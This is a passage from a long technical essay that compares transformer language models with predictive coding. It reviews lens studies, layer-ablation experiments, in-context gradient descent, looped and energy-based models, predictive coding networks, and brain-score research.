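The philosopher Igor Mikhailov (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think?*, nevertheless sees a structural correspondence between attention and the minimisation of free energy. He argues that in both, a system iteratively refines a representation by reducing a discrepancy between its model and the data. He grants that a transformer has no feedback between layers, but a harder problem for his argument is that no part of the attention operation predicts an input and checks the result. Without that check, the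 two processes are alike only in that both refine something gradually.

### Reading predictions from the middle layers

The architecture doesn't determine what the layers learn to do. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to the vectors of earlier layers to get provisional predictions. In GPT-2, these predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one, which looked like a belief settling over several rounds.

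Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method is unreliable. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top "prediction" in more than half the layers was often just the last token the model had received. The lens also systematically favoured some words over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the bias between the final predictions of a small and a large model from the same family was 0.0068 bits.

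One problem is that different layers can store the same information in different formats. To correct for this, Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens. They kept the model fixed and trained a translator for each layer, a linear map plus a constant, to reproduce the model's final prediction as closely as possible. With the tuned lens, the provisional predictions were better at every depth and approached the final one smoothly. Some of the sharp fluctuation that *Surprisal is Not a Theory* found with the logit lens may therefore be an artifact of that lens.

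Smooth convergence is still weak evidence of error correction. The translators are trained to extract the final prediction from each layer, so their output shows how much information about it is available there. A car on a production line also looks more like the finished one at each station, even if no station corrects the work of the last. Belrose and colleagues did find that the features the lens relied on most also tended to have a large influence on the model's own output. The lens therefore picks up something the model uses, but the model may not use it as a prediction.

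Belrose and colleagues also tested iteration more directly. For each layer of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changing the vectors would raise the loss fastest. They then compared this with the change the layer made. At every layer, the change pointed at least slightly against the gradient, toward lower loss, in 95% or more of cases. They call this iterative inference, following earlier research on image classifiers.

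The slope was very shallow. On a scale where −1 means straight downhill and 0 means level, no value was larger than 0.05 in size, so the layers' changes were at least 87 degrees away from the steepest descent. The descent was still far steeper than chance would produce in a space of more than 8 million dimensions, where 95% of random pairs gave values above −0.0006. In the one-unit example, by contrast, every step went straight downhill on free energy.

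The contrast is partly unfair because the gradient in this test depends on the actual next token, which the model doesn't yet have, so no layer could follow it exactly. But for the same reason, the layers can't be calculating this error. Training has shaped them to make updates that usually lower the loss. Image classifiers, which don't predict their input at all, showed the same tendency.

### Do later layers correct earlier ones?

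Belrose and colleagues also deleted one layer of Pythia at a time. Only deleting the first layer did serious damage. Later layers may be making up for the missing one, as an error-correcting system would. In the one-unit example, skipping the second round leaves the belief at 0.5, and the third round then moves it by 0.25 instead of 0.125, because the error is larger. Or the later layers may be doing the same thing as before, and the missing layer's contribution may not have mattered much.

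In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of a model and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on ten maths word problems. In the second half of the network, the contributions changed little, yet these layers still mattered for predicting the next token. Each seems to make its own adjustment, largely independently of the others.

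I would give this result more weight than the lens studies because it bears on whether each layer responds to the error that the last one left, which is what separates correction from mere refinement. If layers did respond this way, removing one should have changed what the later ones did. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change across prompts and positions, which should have made such a response easier to find. Correction is more plausible in the first half of the network, where layers depended more on one another. After the first layer, the updates in that half mostly pointed against the existing contents of the residual stream, as if erasing them. Subtracting a prediction would look like this, but so would removing information that the model no longer uses.

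A second finding fits iteration better. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model does similar work in smaller steps. An iterative method with a smaller step size would also do this, but so would a longer sequence of distinct stages.

If transformers worked like the hybrid network, they should also use more of their depth on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this. They measured how far the influence of a model's layers shifted towards the later ones. This shift didn't increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They used only 20 examples for each level of difficulty, so they could have missed a small effect.

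*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens and reached a different conclusion. In four open models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, function words such as "the" and "of" became the top prediction at earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. When an answer took several tokens, as "New York City" does, the first token needed more layers than the others. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Csordás and colleagues, because Gupta and colleagues recorded when the eventual answer first became readable, whereas Csordás and colleagues recorded which layers affected later computation. An easy word may be readable early even if the remaining layers carry out their usual computation. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) compared right and wrong answers and found only a slight effect. Models tended to settle on wrong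 answers in later layers than right ones, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3, which means they explained less than 9% of the variance.

Gupta and colleagues call their account "Guess-then-Refine". In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final layer. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early guesses. Gupta and colleagues explain that the early layers haven't yet gathered much context. Similarly, a forecaster who knows nothing about a sentence does best to guess a common word, and changes her guess as she learns more. Starting from the base rate and adjusting to the evidence resembles predictive coding, where a belief can start at the prior, but new information can account for the change without any error signal.

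The layers also seem to do different jobs. Given a multiple-choice question, the models first brought the valid options (A, B, C and D) to the top of the ranking and then chose among them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by copying activations from a different task, labeling a text "positive" or "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the activations into an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied them into a late layer. A predictive coding network applies the same updating rule on every round, whereas a transformer has separate weights in each layer and can use them for separate stages.

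A single pass therefore looks most like amortised inference in stages. An ordinary transformer fails the strict version of the inference test, which requires errors to pass between levels until they settle. Most of these experiments used models released between 2019 and 2024, so they provide no direct evidence about the internals of the strongest models of 2026. Still, greater size alone would not enable a model to pass the strict test, because a single pass has no downward connections, however many layers the model has.

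### Gradient descent inside the prompt

The best case for error correction within a forward pass comes from in-context learning, where the prompt contains examples with answers that give the model targets. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the layers use those targets to fit a small model to the examples. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a model's weights in the direction that reduces its error. It normally happens in training, but on this hypothesis a forward pass imitates it while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

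Suppose a prompt contains two examples: an input of 1 with the answer 2, and an input of 2 with the answer 4. The question is what answer goes with 3. A simple model would predict w times the input, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives

w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

and so predicts 3 for the new input. Attention can do the same sum. It compares the new input with each example's input by multiplying them, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these as weights on the answers: 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3. This requires linear attention, a simplified kind that leaves out the usual step of scaling the weights to add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single layer of it is enough for one step of gradient descent.

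The prediction is still too low, since the examples suggest doubling the input. With w = 1, the errors on the two examples are 1 and 2. If the layer replaces the original answers in the residual stream with these errors, the next layer can repeat the operation on them, raising w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. A third layer gives 5.25, and further layers would approach 6, each halving the remaining distance as in the one-unit example. Such a network would represent prediction errors explicitly and reduce them layer by layer, even though it has no downward connections.

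Other researchers had shown that trained transformers perform as well on such tasks as models fitted by gradient descent. Matching performance alone doesn't show that a transformer uses gradient descent, just as an answer of 1 doesn't show that a network halved its input. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers that had only attention layers and found that the learned weights matched their construction.

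It is less clear that language models do this after pretraining on ordinary text, a question that *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) examine. One difficulty is that the sums above are the same whatever order the examples come in, whereas order strongly affected Xie and colleagues' networks. A version of gradient descent that took the examples one at a time could depend on their order, though it would need a different construction. Another difficulty is that language models often have less to learn from a prompt than the hypothesis assumes. On Xie and colleagues' theory, the examples only help the model recognise a task it already knows from pretraining, so it doesn't fit new weights.

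The construction shows that a transformer can correct errors within a pass, and small transformers trained on suitable tasks appear to learn to do this. Large language models may do some of their in-context learning this way. But these are errors on the examples in a prompt, so correcting them wouldn't show that the model interprets ordinary text by predictive coding.

### Models built to loop

Even if ordinary transformers don't iterate, designers can build ones that do. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model with recurrent depth, meaning it runs one block of layers repeatedly before predicting a token. The block starts from a random state and receives the input text again on every round. Running more rounds adds computation without adding weights.

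This removes one of the differences from predictive coding, because the same rule now applies on every round. But training still scores only the prediction made after the last round, and nothing in the design requires a round to compare a prediction with the input. The block might learn to do so, since it has access to both its previous state and the text. Evidence that the state settles wouldn't show that it had, because a repeated computation can settle without predicting anything. For example, repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians leads to 0.739 from any starting number. Only a study of a recurrent-depth model's internals could show that it has learned to correct errors.

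Csordás and colleagues question whether looping in this way helps models adjust their computation to suit a problem. Recurrence may help if the architecture causes models to use a fixed amount of depth, but they argue that such methods are "fundamentally flawed" if the pretraining objective is the cause. They tested small models trained on maths, including one that reuses its layers, and found that this model used more of its depth than a standard transformer. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in its training data, the layer-sharing model's accuracy was 63% when trained to predict only the answers and 36% when trained to predict the questions too. The standard transformer scored 48% and 41%. Both the architecture and the objective therefore seem to matter, though the measurements of depth came from only four examples.

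Energy-based transformers, which Alexi Gladstone and colleagues introduced in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), have a loop with an explicit quantity to reduce. An ordinary language model takes a context and outputs a prediction. An energy-based transformer takes a context together with a candidate prediction, and outputs a single number, the energy, which is low when the two fit well. To make a prediction, it starts from a random candidate and repeatedly adjusts it downhill:

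ŷ ← ŷ − α × (gradient of the energy with respect to ŷ)

where ŷ is the candidate and α the step size. This has the same form as the belief update in predictive coding, and the F of the one-unit example is itself an energy. The difference lies in what the energy measures. In predictive coding, it is a sum of squared errors, and at least one of them compares a prediction with an input that has arrived. An energy-based language model scores how plausible a continuation is before the real one arrives. Its loop reduces a learned measure of poor fit, which need not contain any prediction error.

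Still, this is iterative inference in a full sense. If the next token counts as the hidden variable and the context as the evidence, the model searches for a value that fits the evidence. It would pass a version of the inference test that required only that a belief settle under a common objective, but it lacks predictive coding's hierarchy of predictions and errors.

### Thinking in text

The most advanced language models iterate by using chain of thought. Each token of the reasoning becomes input for the next pass, so information from the top layer returns to the bottom. Csordás and colleagues describe this as full recurrence, with the limitation that only discrete symbols can return to the bottom layer. A vector that represented two possibilities at once must therefore be reduced to one word.

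Usually, this loop extends a computation. To multiply 17 by 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. Each line makes the next one easier, but no line is a prediction that a later line corrects. Suppose instead that the model writes 418 and checks it by dividing by 24. The result is about 17.4 rather than the expected 17, and the model uses this mismatch to find the mistake and revise its answer. This is error correction, and it can continue until the check succeeds.

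In predictive coding, comparison is part of the mechanism and happens at every level on every round. In a chain of thought, it happens only when the model writes a check, which it does because training has made such text likely. The check can repeat the answer's mistake, since the same weights produce both. And because the model generated both of the numbers being compared, a mismatch shows only that its text is inconsistent. The mismatch is an error about the world only if something outside the model, such as a program it has run, supplies one of the numbers.

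A model may not reach its answer through the steps it writes. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites evidence that models sometimes represent the correct answer internally before they write the reasoning for it. In those cases the text would be a justification after the fact. One test is to alter an intermediate step and see whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning played little part in the inference, even if it appears to correct a mistake.

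## What have neural networks modelled on predictive coding achieved?

Networks modelled on predictive coding have learned to predict video, recognise images and translate sentences. On some small tasks they match networks that learn by backpropagation, but nobody has yet shown that they can compete at the scale of a modern language model. Few of them implement the whole theory. PredNet passes errors up a hierarchy but learns by backpropagation. Contrastive predictive coding keeps the aim of predicting but drops most of the rest. Other networks learn from local prediction errors but, once trained, usually run like any ordinary network.

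### Passing errors up a hierarchy

PredNet, which William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox introduced in 2016, predicts the next frame of a video. Each layer has a representation, a prediction and a set of error units. For every frame, the network makes two sweeps:

1. From the top down, each layer updates its representation, using its own previous state, its last error and the representation in the layer above.
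2. From the bottom up, each layer predicts its input, subtracts the prediction and passes the error to the layer above as that layer's input.

The error units come in pairs because, like neurons, they can't have negative activity. If PredNet predicts a brightness of 0.6 for a pixel and the true value is 0.9, one unit outputs 0.3 and its partner outputs 0. If the prediction is too high, the partner responds instead.

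PredNet is much closer to Rao and Ballard's model than a transformer is, but it differs in two ways. Each higher layer predicts a processed version of the errors from the layer below, instead of that layer's activity, because the layer below passes up only its errors. PredNet also updates its representations once per frame, instead of repeatedly until the errors settle.

In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) draw six requirements for predictive coding from the literature: a hierarchy whose levels repeat the same task, a part that predicts incoming signals, learning from prediction errors, separate units for predictions and errors, weight changes that depend only on nearby signals, and probabilistic predictions. This list is more lenient than the strict inference test because it doesn't require settling over repeated rounds. By their count, PredNet meets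 the first four requirements. It fails the fifth because backpropagation carries information through the whole network, and the sixth because it outputs a single frame without probabilities.

The objection about local learning goes back to a 2020 critical review by Roshan Rane and colleagues, which concluded that PredNet didn't fully follow predictive coding. They also gave the network the type of action in the video as a top-down hint. This improved its predictions on synthetic videos but not on a harder set of real ones.

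PredNet predicted fairly well for its time. Gütlin and colleagues report that on videos of people moving, it scored 38.9 decibels on a standard measure of image fidelity, while a competing model from the same year scored 42.1. The scale is logarithmic, so PredNet's squared error was about twice as large.

Its record as a model of the brain is mixed. Lotter and colleagues reported in 2020 that it reproduced a range of effects, including motion illusions and the timing of single neurons' responses. But Gütlin and colleagues cite later studies in which it failed to reproduce experimental hallmarks of predictive coding, and one in which its activity resembled the brain's much less than other deep networks' activity did. A network can evidently send errors upwards without predicting well or being a good model of the cortex.

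### Predicting representations instead of inputs

Much of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of leaves behind a pedestrian. A network that predicts every pixel has to model it anyway. Contrastive predictive coding, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids this by predicting a representation of the future. One network encodes each piece of the input as a vector. A second network summarises the past vectors, and the system uses this summary to predict a future vector. During training, the system must pick out the real future from a set of decoys.

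The InfoNCE loss measures how well it does this:

L = −E[ ln ( f(x⁺, c) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, c) ) ]

Here c is the context, x⁺ is the real future, and the sum covers all N candidates, including the real one. The score f is high when a candidate's vector matches the vector predicted from the context.

Bayes' rule shows what the best score would be. The real future comes from p(x|c), and each decoy comes from p(x), the overall distribution. If candidate i is the real one, the probability of the whole line-up is p(xᵢ|c) multiplied by p(xⱼ) for every decoy. Dividing this by p(x) for all the candidates, which doesn't depend on i, leaves a simple ratio:

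r(xᵢ) = p(xᵢ|c) / p(xᵢ)

The probability that candidate i is real is therefore r(xᵢ) / Σⱼ r(xⱼ). InfoNCE is the average surprise at the correct answer, so it is lowest when the scores f are proportional to these ratios.

In the earlier example, the word "score" had a probability of 0.8 in a text about sport and 0.5 overall. Suppose the only other possible word is "stir", with a probability of 0.2 in a text about sport and 0.5 overall. If the context shows that the topic is sport, the ratios are 1.6 for "score" and 0.4 for "stir". When the candidates are one "score" and one "stir", the best guess is "score", which has a probability of 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8 of being the real continuation.

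The loss also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between context and future, which is how much each reveals about the other. Without the context, the uncertainty about which of N candidates is real is ln N. With it, the remaining uncertainty is at most L. The context can't reveal more about the line-up than it reveals about the future itself, so

I(x; c) ≥ ln N − L

With two candidates, the lowest possible loss in the example is 0.597 nats. The bound is then 0.693 − 0.597 = 0.096 nats, half the true value of 0.193. Adding decoys brings the bound closer to the true value.

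Next-token loss has a similar form, with every token in the vocabulary as a candidate. A language model can score them all, but nobody could list every possible video frame, so the case for predicting representations is weaker for text than for video. A language model also learns p(x|c), from which a program can sample, while a contrastive network learns only the factor by which the context raises or lowers the probability of x. Recovering the 0.8 for "score" means multiplying 1.6 by the word's overall probability of 0.5, which the contrastive network doesn't supply.

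Contrastive predictive coding relies on the idea that predicting future input is a good way to learn about the causes of present input, but it lacks most of the features that define predictive coding. No level sends predictions down to another, no units carry errors up, and the original version learns by backpropagation.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) train without decoys. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes them as dividing an image or video into a visible part and a hidden part, then predicting the representation of the hidden part from that of the visible one. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual representations. Without decoys, a network can predict perfectly but learn nothing by encoding every input as the same vector. Designers have to prevent this collapse in another way, for instance by adding a loss term that keeps the vectors varied.

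JEPAs first proved useful for recognising images and video, and more recent versions control robots. Yann LeCun, an influential advocate of the approach, proposed a hierarchy of JEPAs that would plan at several timescales. In the versions researchers have since built, the predictor also takes a possible action as input. The system predicts the representations that different sequences of actions would lead to, and chooses a sequence whose final representation is close to that of the goal. Huang reports that these planners can match or outperform systems that reconstruct their observations, and that one planner, pretrained extensively on internet video, could manipulate objects without training on the task.

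Huang objects that existing JEPAs predict a single vector with no measure of uncertainty, and proposes one that predicts a distribution. In a small simulation with distracting noise, this version ignored the noise, while networks that reconstructed the input were misled by it. The simulated system was linear, so the result illustrates the argument for predicting representations but does not show how much this matters in realistic video.

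Huang acknowledges that the design omits preferences, the evaluation of plans, and the probability of sensory input given its causes. Without that probability, it isn't a generative model of observations. A JEPA resembles the higher levels of Rao and Ballard's hierarchy, which also predict representations, but it lacks the bottom level that ties them to the input.

### Replacing backpropagation

Predictive coding can also replace backpropagation in training ordinary networks. Its appeal is that learning is local, meaning that the change to a weight depends only on the activity and the error on either side of the connection. In backpropagation, the change depends on all the weights between that connection and the output, and it is hard to see how a synapse could obtain this information.

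In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed how to train a classifier using predictive coding. Their method holds the input fixed at one end of the network and the correct answer at the other, then lets the activity in between settle before changing the weights. Predictions in these networks run from the input towards the output, the opposite direction to those in Rao and Ballard's model.

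In a network with one hidden unit and two weights, both equal to 1, an input of 1 produces a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 1. If the target is 2, the output error is 1, and backpropagation would change both weights in proportion to that error. In predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at 1.5. It is then 0.5 above the value predicted from the input, and the output predicted from it is 0.5 below the target. Each weight changes in proportion to the error after it times the activity before it, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first weight and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the second.

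The two methods thus divide the correction between the weights differently, but the difference is smaller when the error is small. With a target of 1.02, backpropagation changes both weights by 0.02, and predictive coding changes them by 0.01 and 0.0101. Predictive coding's steps are about half as large, but in almost the same proportion. More generally, Whittington and Bogacz found that predictive coding's updates approximate those of backpropagation when the correct answer is close to the network's output, as Pinchetti, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) state in *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions*.

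Other researchers, including Beren Millidge and Robert Rosenbaum, studied how to make the match with backpropagation closer or exact. One way is the fixed-prediction assumption, which holds every prediction at its initial value while the activity settles. In the example, the output error then stays at 1, and the hidden unit's activity changes until its error is also 1. If the second weight's update uses the hidden unit's initial activity, both weight updates equal 1, as in backpropagation.

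Potter and Rhodes (2026) point out in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* that fixing the predictions, which lets predictive coding reproduce backpropagation exactly, means the settling process no longer minimises free energy. The settled activity also no longer approximates a belief about hidden causes, so the network loses the property that made predictive coding a theory of perception.

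Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that differing from backpropagation can be an advantage. They call the effect prospective configuration, because the network first finds the activity it should have and then changes its weights to produce it. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day, with an injured ear, it smells the salmon but hears nothing. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

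Suppose the sight of the river drives one hidden unit, which drives the expectations of both sound and smell, and all the weights and activities start at 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight to the hidden unit, which both expectations share. After a step of size 0.1, the expected sound falls to 0.81, but the expected smell falls too, to 0.9. In predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at 0.67, where it predicts too little smell. This error strengthens the connection from the hidden unit to the smell, which offsets most of the drop in expected smell. The expected sound falls to 0.92 and the expected smell only to 0.99. Predictive coding learns less in this step, but for the same reduction in expected sound, the expected smell falls less than a third as much.

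Potter and Rhodes mention reports that predictive coding can learn from fewer examples than backpropagation and do better when data arrive one at a time, but they found no measurable difference between the two in their own experiments.

After training, a predictive coding network runs much like one trained by backpropagation. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains that when no correct answer is fixed at the output, the network's activity settles to the same values as one ordinary forward pass would produce. Every layer can match its prediction exactly, leaving no errors to reduce. A developer can therefore train a network by backpropagation and later adapt it by predictive coding, or the other way round.

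A language model's learning rule is therefore weak evidence of whether it passes the inference test. A transformer trained by predictive coding in this form would still predict each token in one pass through its layers.

### Deeper networks and language

Standard predictive coding assumes that errors follow a bell curve. This assumption suits transformers badly because attention produces sets of weights that add up to 1. Pinchetti and colleagues replaced the squared error in the layers that produce these weights with the KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions. They then trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 200,000 samples of English text, each at most 32 tokens long.

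Their results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The new version came within 0.08 nats per token of backpropagation, while the standard version was 1.29 nats worse. *Brain-inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive Coding* (2023) summarises the finding as predictive coding transformers performing almost as well as standard ones of the same complexity. That is accurate for these networks, but both had a perplexity above 160, which makes them very weak language models.

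Depth was another obstacle. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, traced it to two problems. The starting activity can vanish or grow without limit as it passes through the layers of a deep network. Settling also slows down, because the energy the network must reduce comes to resemble a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. A step small enough to be safe on the sides makes little progress along the floor.

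Their method, μPC, solves the first problem by rescaling each layer according to the network's width and depth. It doesn't solve the second, but it seems to start the activity closer to where it will settle. With it, Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of up to 128 layers. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after five passes through the data, and about 89% on a similar set of clothing images after fewer than 15. Much shallower networks also pass these easy tests, so the achievement was stable training at a depth where earlier versions had failed.

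Training also took a lot of computation. The networks used as many rounds of settling as they had hidden layers, whereas backpropagation needs only one pass forwards and one back. A single round gave worse results, especially in deep networks. Innocenti and colleagues left a comparison of the two methods' computing requirements to future work.

They also proved that, in a simplified network without nonlinear units, μPC computes the same updates as backpropagation when the network is far wider than it is deep. In their tests, the updates matched well at the start of training once the width was about 32 times the depth, but they diverged as training went on. Their deepest networks were only four times as wide as deep, so similarity to backpropagation probably doesn't explain these networks' success.

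Results are weaker on harder images. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* describes variants that performed about as well as backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but were less competitive on the much larger ImageNet. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) still lists ImageNet as future work for μPC.

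Potter and Rhodes obtained closer matches on language with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state forward. In temporal predictive coding, the network predicts its next state, then adjusts that state to fit the next token. The standard learning rule accounts only for how a weight affected the current step, so it misses effects that appear later. Potter and Rhodes added a running record of how each weight has influenced the state so far, which they borrowed from an older algorithm called real-time recurrent learning. On a simple test of repeating 30 digits after a delay of 10 steps, accuracy was about 40% without the record and 99.99% with it.

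| Test | Backpropagation | Adapted predictive coding | Standard predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, English text (perplexity, lower is better) | 162.64 | 175.90 | 590.08 |
| Recurrent network, Wikipedia text (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.864 | 1.865 | 2.020 |
| Recurrent network, English–French translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 20.29 | 20.23 | 4.75 |

The first row comes from Pinchetti and colleagues, and the others come from Potter and Rhodes. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. The Wikipedia network had 1.3 million trainable weights. The translation network, the largest of these language models, had 13.4 million, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 5,000 times as many.

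The results in the last two rows agree closely partly because Potter and Rhodes tuned the settling process by hand so that its updates pointed in nearly the same direction as backpropagation's. They also used ready-made token vectors, which stayed fixed during training, and ran the translation experiment only once for each method. The results show that a local rule can replace backpropagation in a small recurrent language model, but each network had only one recurrent layer, so they don't show how closely the two methods would match in a deep one.

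### What the extra machinery offers

The best predictors of text are transformers trained by backpropagation, which have no error units or downward connections, so strong prediction has not required predictive coding's machinery. Hardware may account for some of their lead. Rao and colleagues observe that transformers take advantage of current graphics processors. Predictive coding also has to repeat its settling rounds before each change to the weights, which adds computation to training. The comparison therefore shows only which method works best on today's chips.

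Gütlin and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training several versions of their Predictive Brain Networks on natural video, adding or removing one part of the theory at a time. These networks combine all three lines of work. Each level encodes its input and predicts its next input, and a contrastive loss scores the prediction. The main version blocks training signals from passing between levels, so all learning is local.

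The main version consistently beat PredNet at recognising human actions and came close to matching ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, two standard image networks. Local learning therefore reduced performance relatively little. Subtracting predictions from the input, the step most characteristic of Rao and Ballard's model, generally reduced it more. In 21 of 28 comparisons, the activity of the versions that subtracted also resembled recordings from human visual cortex significantly less than the activity of the standard image networks did.

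Gütlin and colleagues suggest that subtraction removes whatever the network predicts well, so higher levels never receive it. A familiar face, for example, might leave them almost no signal to use. This doesn't have to happen, since in Rao and Ballard's model a higher level keeps its estimate when the error drops to zero. Still, the result suggests that a network can benefit from top-down predictions without sending only the errors upwards.

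The main version also reproduced a response seen in macaques that a purely feedforward network can't produce. In an earlier experiment, macaques learned which face would follow another. When the second face then appeared from the wrong angle or belonged to the wrong person, a lower visual area produced an error signal. The error about the angle soon faded, but the error about the person persisted, which suggests that information about identity had reached the area from higher ones. After training on similar sequences, the two lowest layers of the network showed the same pattern. This makes such networks useful for testing theories of the cortex, however well they predict.

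Predictive coding can also correct a network while it is in use. Potter and Rhodes trained a network to predict the flight of a small drone from its motor commands. Without corrections, the predicted position was off by 0.81 metres after two seconds. When the network received the drone's true state every tenth of a second and adjusted its own state by settling, the error fell to 0.40 metres. When a one-pass mapping replaced the network's state at the same moments instead, the error was 0.56 metres. With corrections only once a second, the two methods had nearly equal errors.

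When Potter and Rhodes let the corrected states carry forward during training, the training error fell well below its usual level, but the network became substantially worse at predicting unaided. The corrections kept repairing its mistakes, so training did less to teach it to avoid them. In their main experiments, they therefore used the corrected states only to compute weight changes and then discarded them.

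The other promised benefit is efficiency on neuromorphic chips, which spread memory and computation over many small units, somewhat as a brain does. A learning rule that needs only nearby signals suits these chips. Backpropagation can run on them too, but Potter and Rhodes note that an implementation on Intel's Loihi chip needed extra circuits to carry errors, store activity and coordinate the stages. Their method cut the memory for tracking past influences in the drone network by a factor of 52, but the saving comes from the running record, not from predictive coding. They did not measure energy use or the amount of computation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* states that predictive coding will clearly need hardware other than standard graphics processors to compete with backpropagation.

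## Do resemblances to brain recordings show that brains and language models work alike?

Resemblances to brain recordings show that brains and language models carry some of the same information about language, but not that they process it in the same way. Different computations can produce the same information, so a statistical fit between two systems doesn't reveal which computation either one uses. Neuroscientists have nevertheless drawn strong conclusions from such fits. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) described its fits as "computationally explicit evidence" that predictive processing fundamentally shapes how people understand language.

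### Fitting a language model to a brain

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a description of what a person is hearing or reading. When the description comes from a language model, researchers build the encoding model as follows:

1. Record a person's brain activity while she listens to a story.
2. Run the language model on the transcript and save its activations for each word, usually from a single layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, these are 768 numbers per word.
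3. Using part of the story, fit a linear map from these numbers to the activity at one place in the brain.
4. Use the map to predict the activity during the rest of the story.
5. Correlate the predicted activity with the recorded activity.

The result is often called a brain score:

R = corr(W·X, Y)

where X is the language model's activations, W the fitted map and Y the recording. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

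Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, applied this method to recordings of 304 people who had listened to an average of 26 minutes of stories. The recordings were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks slow changes in blood flow. GPT-2's highest average score was 0.23, in a region of the temporal lobe, which means it explained about 5% of the variance there (0.23 squared). But fMRI is noisy, so no model could score close to 1. To estimate the highest achievable score, Caucheteux and colleagues predicted each person's activity from that of other people who heard the same story. GPT-2 reached 60% of this estimate.

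A high score means that a weighted sum of the activations tracks the recording. It doesn't show how either system arrived at its values.

Much simpler descriptions can also fit the recordings. Caucheteux and colleagues found that scores based only on the rate of words also peaked in the language regions. Brain activity also changes slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike. If some are used for fitting and others for testing, a model can score well using only the approximate time of each moment. Caucheteux and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on continuous stretches of the recording. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, by Feghhi and colleagues (2024), warns against relying too heavily on brain scores.

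### Better predictors, better fits

Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit brain recordings better. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) reported a similar pattern in 102 people's responses to 400 separate sentences. Perhaps the brain shares the objective of predicting the next word. But the objective does not fully explain the fit, because Schrimpf and colleagues found that a model's architecture also contributed substantially.

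Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, reproduced the correlation and then showed that little follows from it. They tested 97 representations of language, from sources including language models, translation systems and programs that label parts of speech, on fMRI recordings of five people who listened to about five hours of podcasts. The correlation between how well a representation predicted the next word and how well it fitted the brain recordings was 0.847.

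They also measured how general each representation was by testing how well a 20-number summary of it could reconstruct the other representations. Generality correlated with brain fit at 0.864, which was not significantly different from the correlation for next-word prediction. They then measured how well each representation could reconstruct the activations of an English-to-German translation system. This correlated with brain fit at 0.780, although none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. If the correlation for next-word prediction showed that the brain's objective is to predict the next word, this one would show that the brain is also translating into German.

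Antonello and Huth propose that predicting text is one of several ways to discover useful features of language, such as a word's part of speech or the topic of a passage. A brain needs such features whatever its objective, so any system that finds them will fit brain recordings fairly well. Antonello and Huth's correlations can't prove this either, because the three measures rise and fall together.

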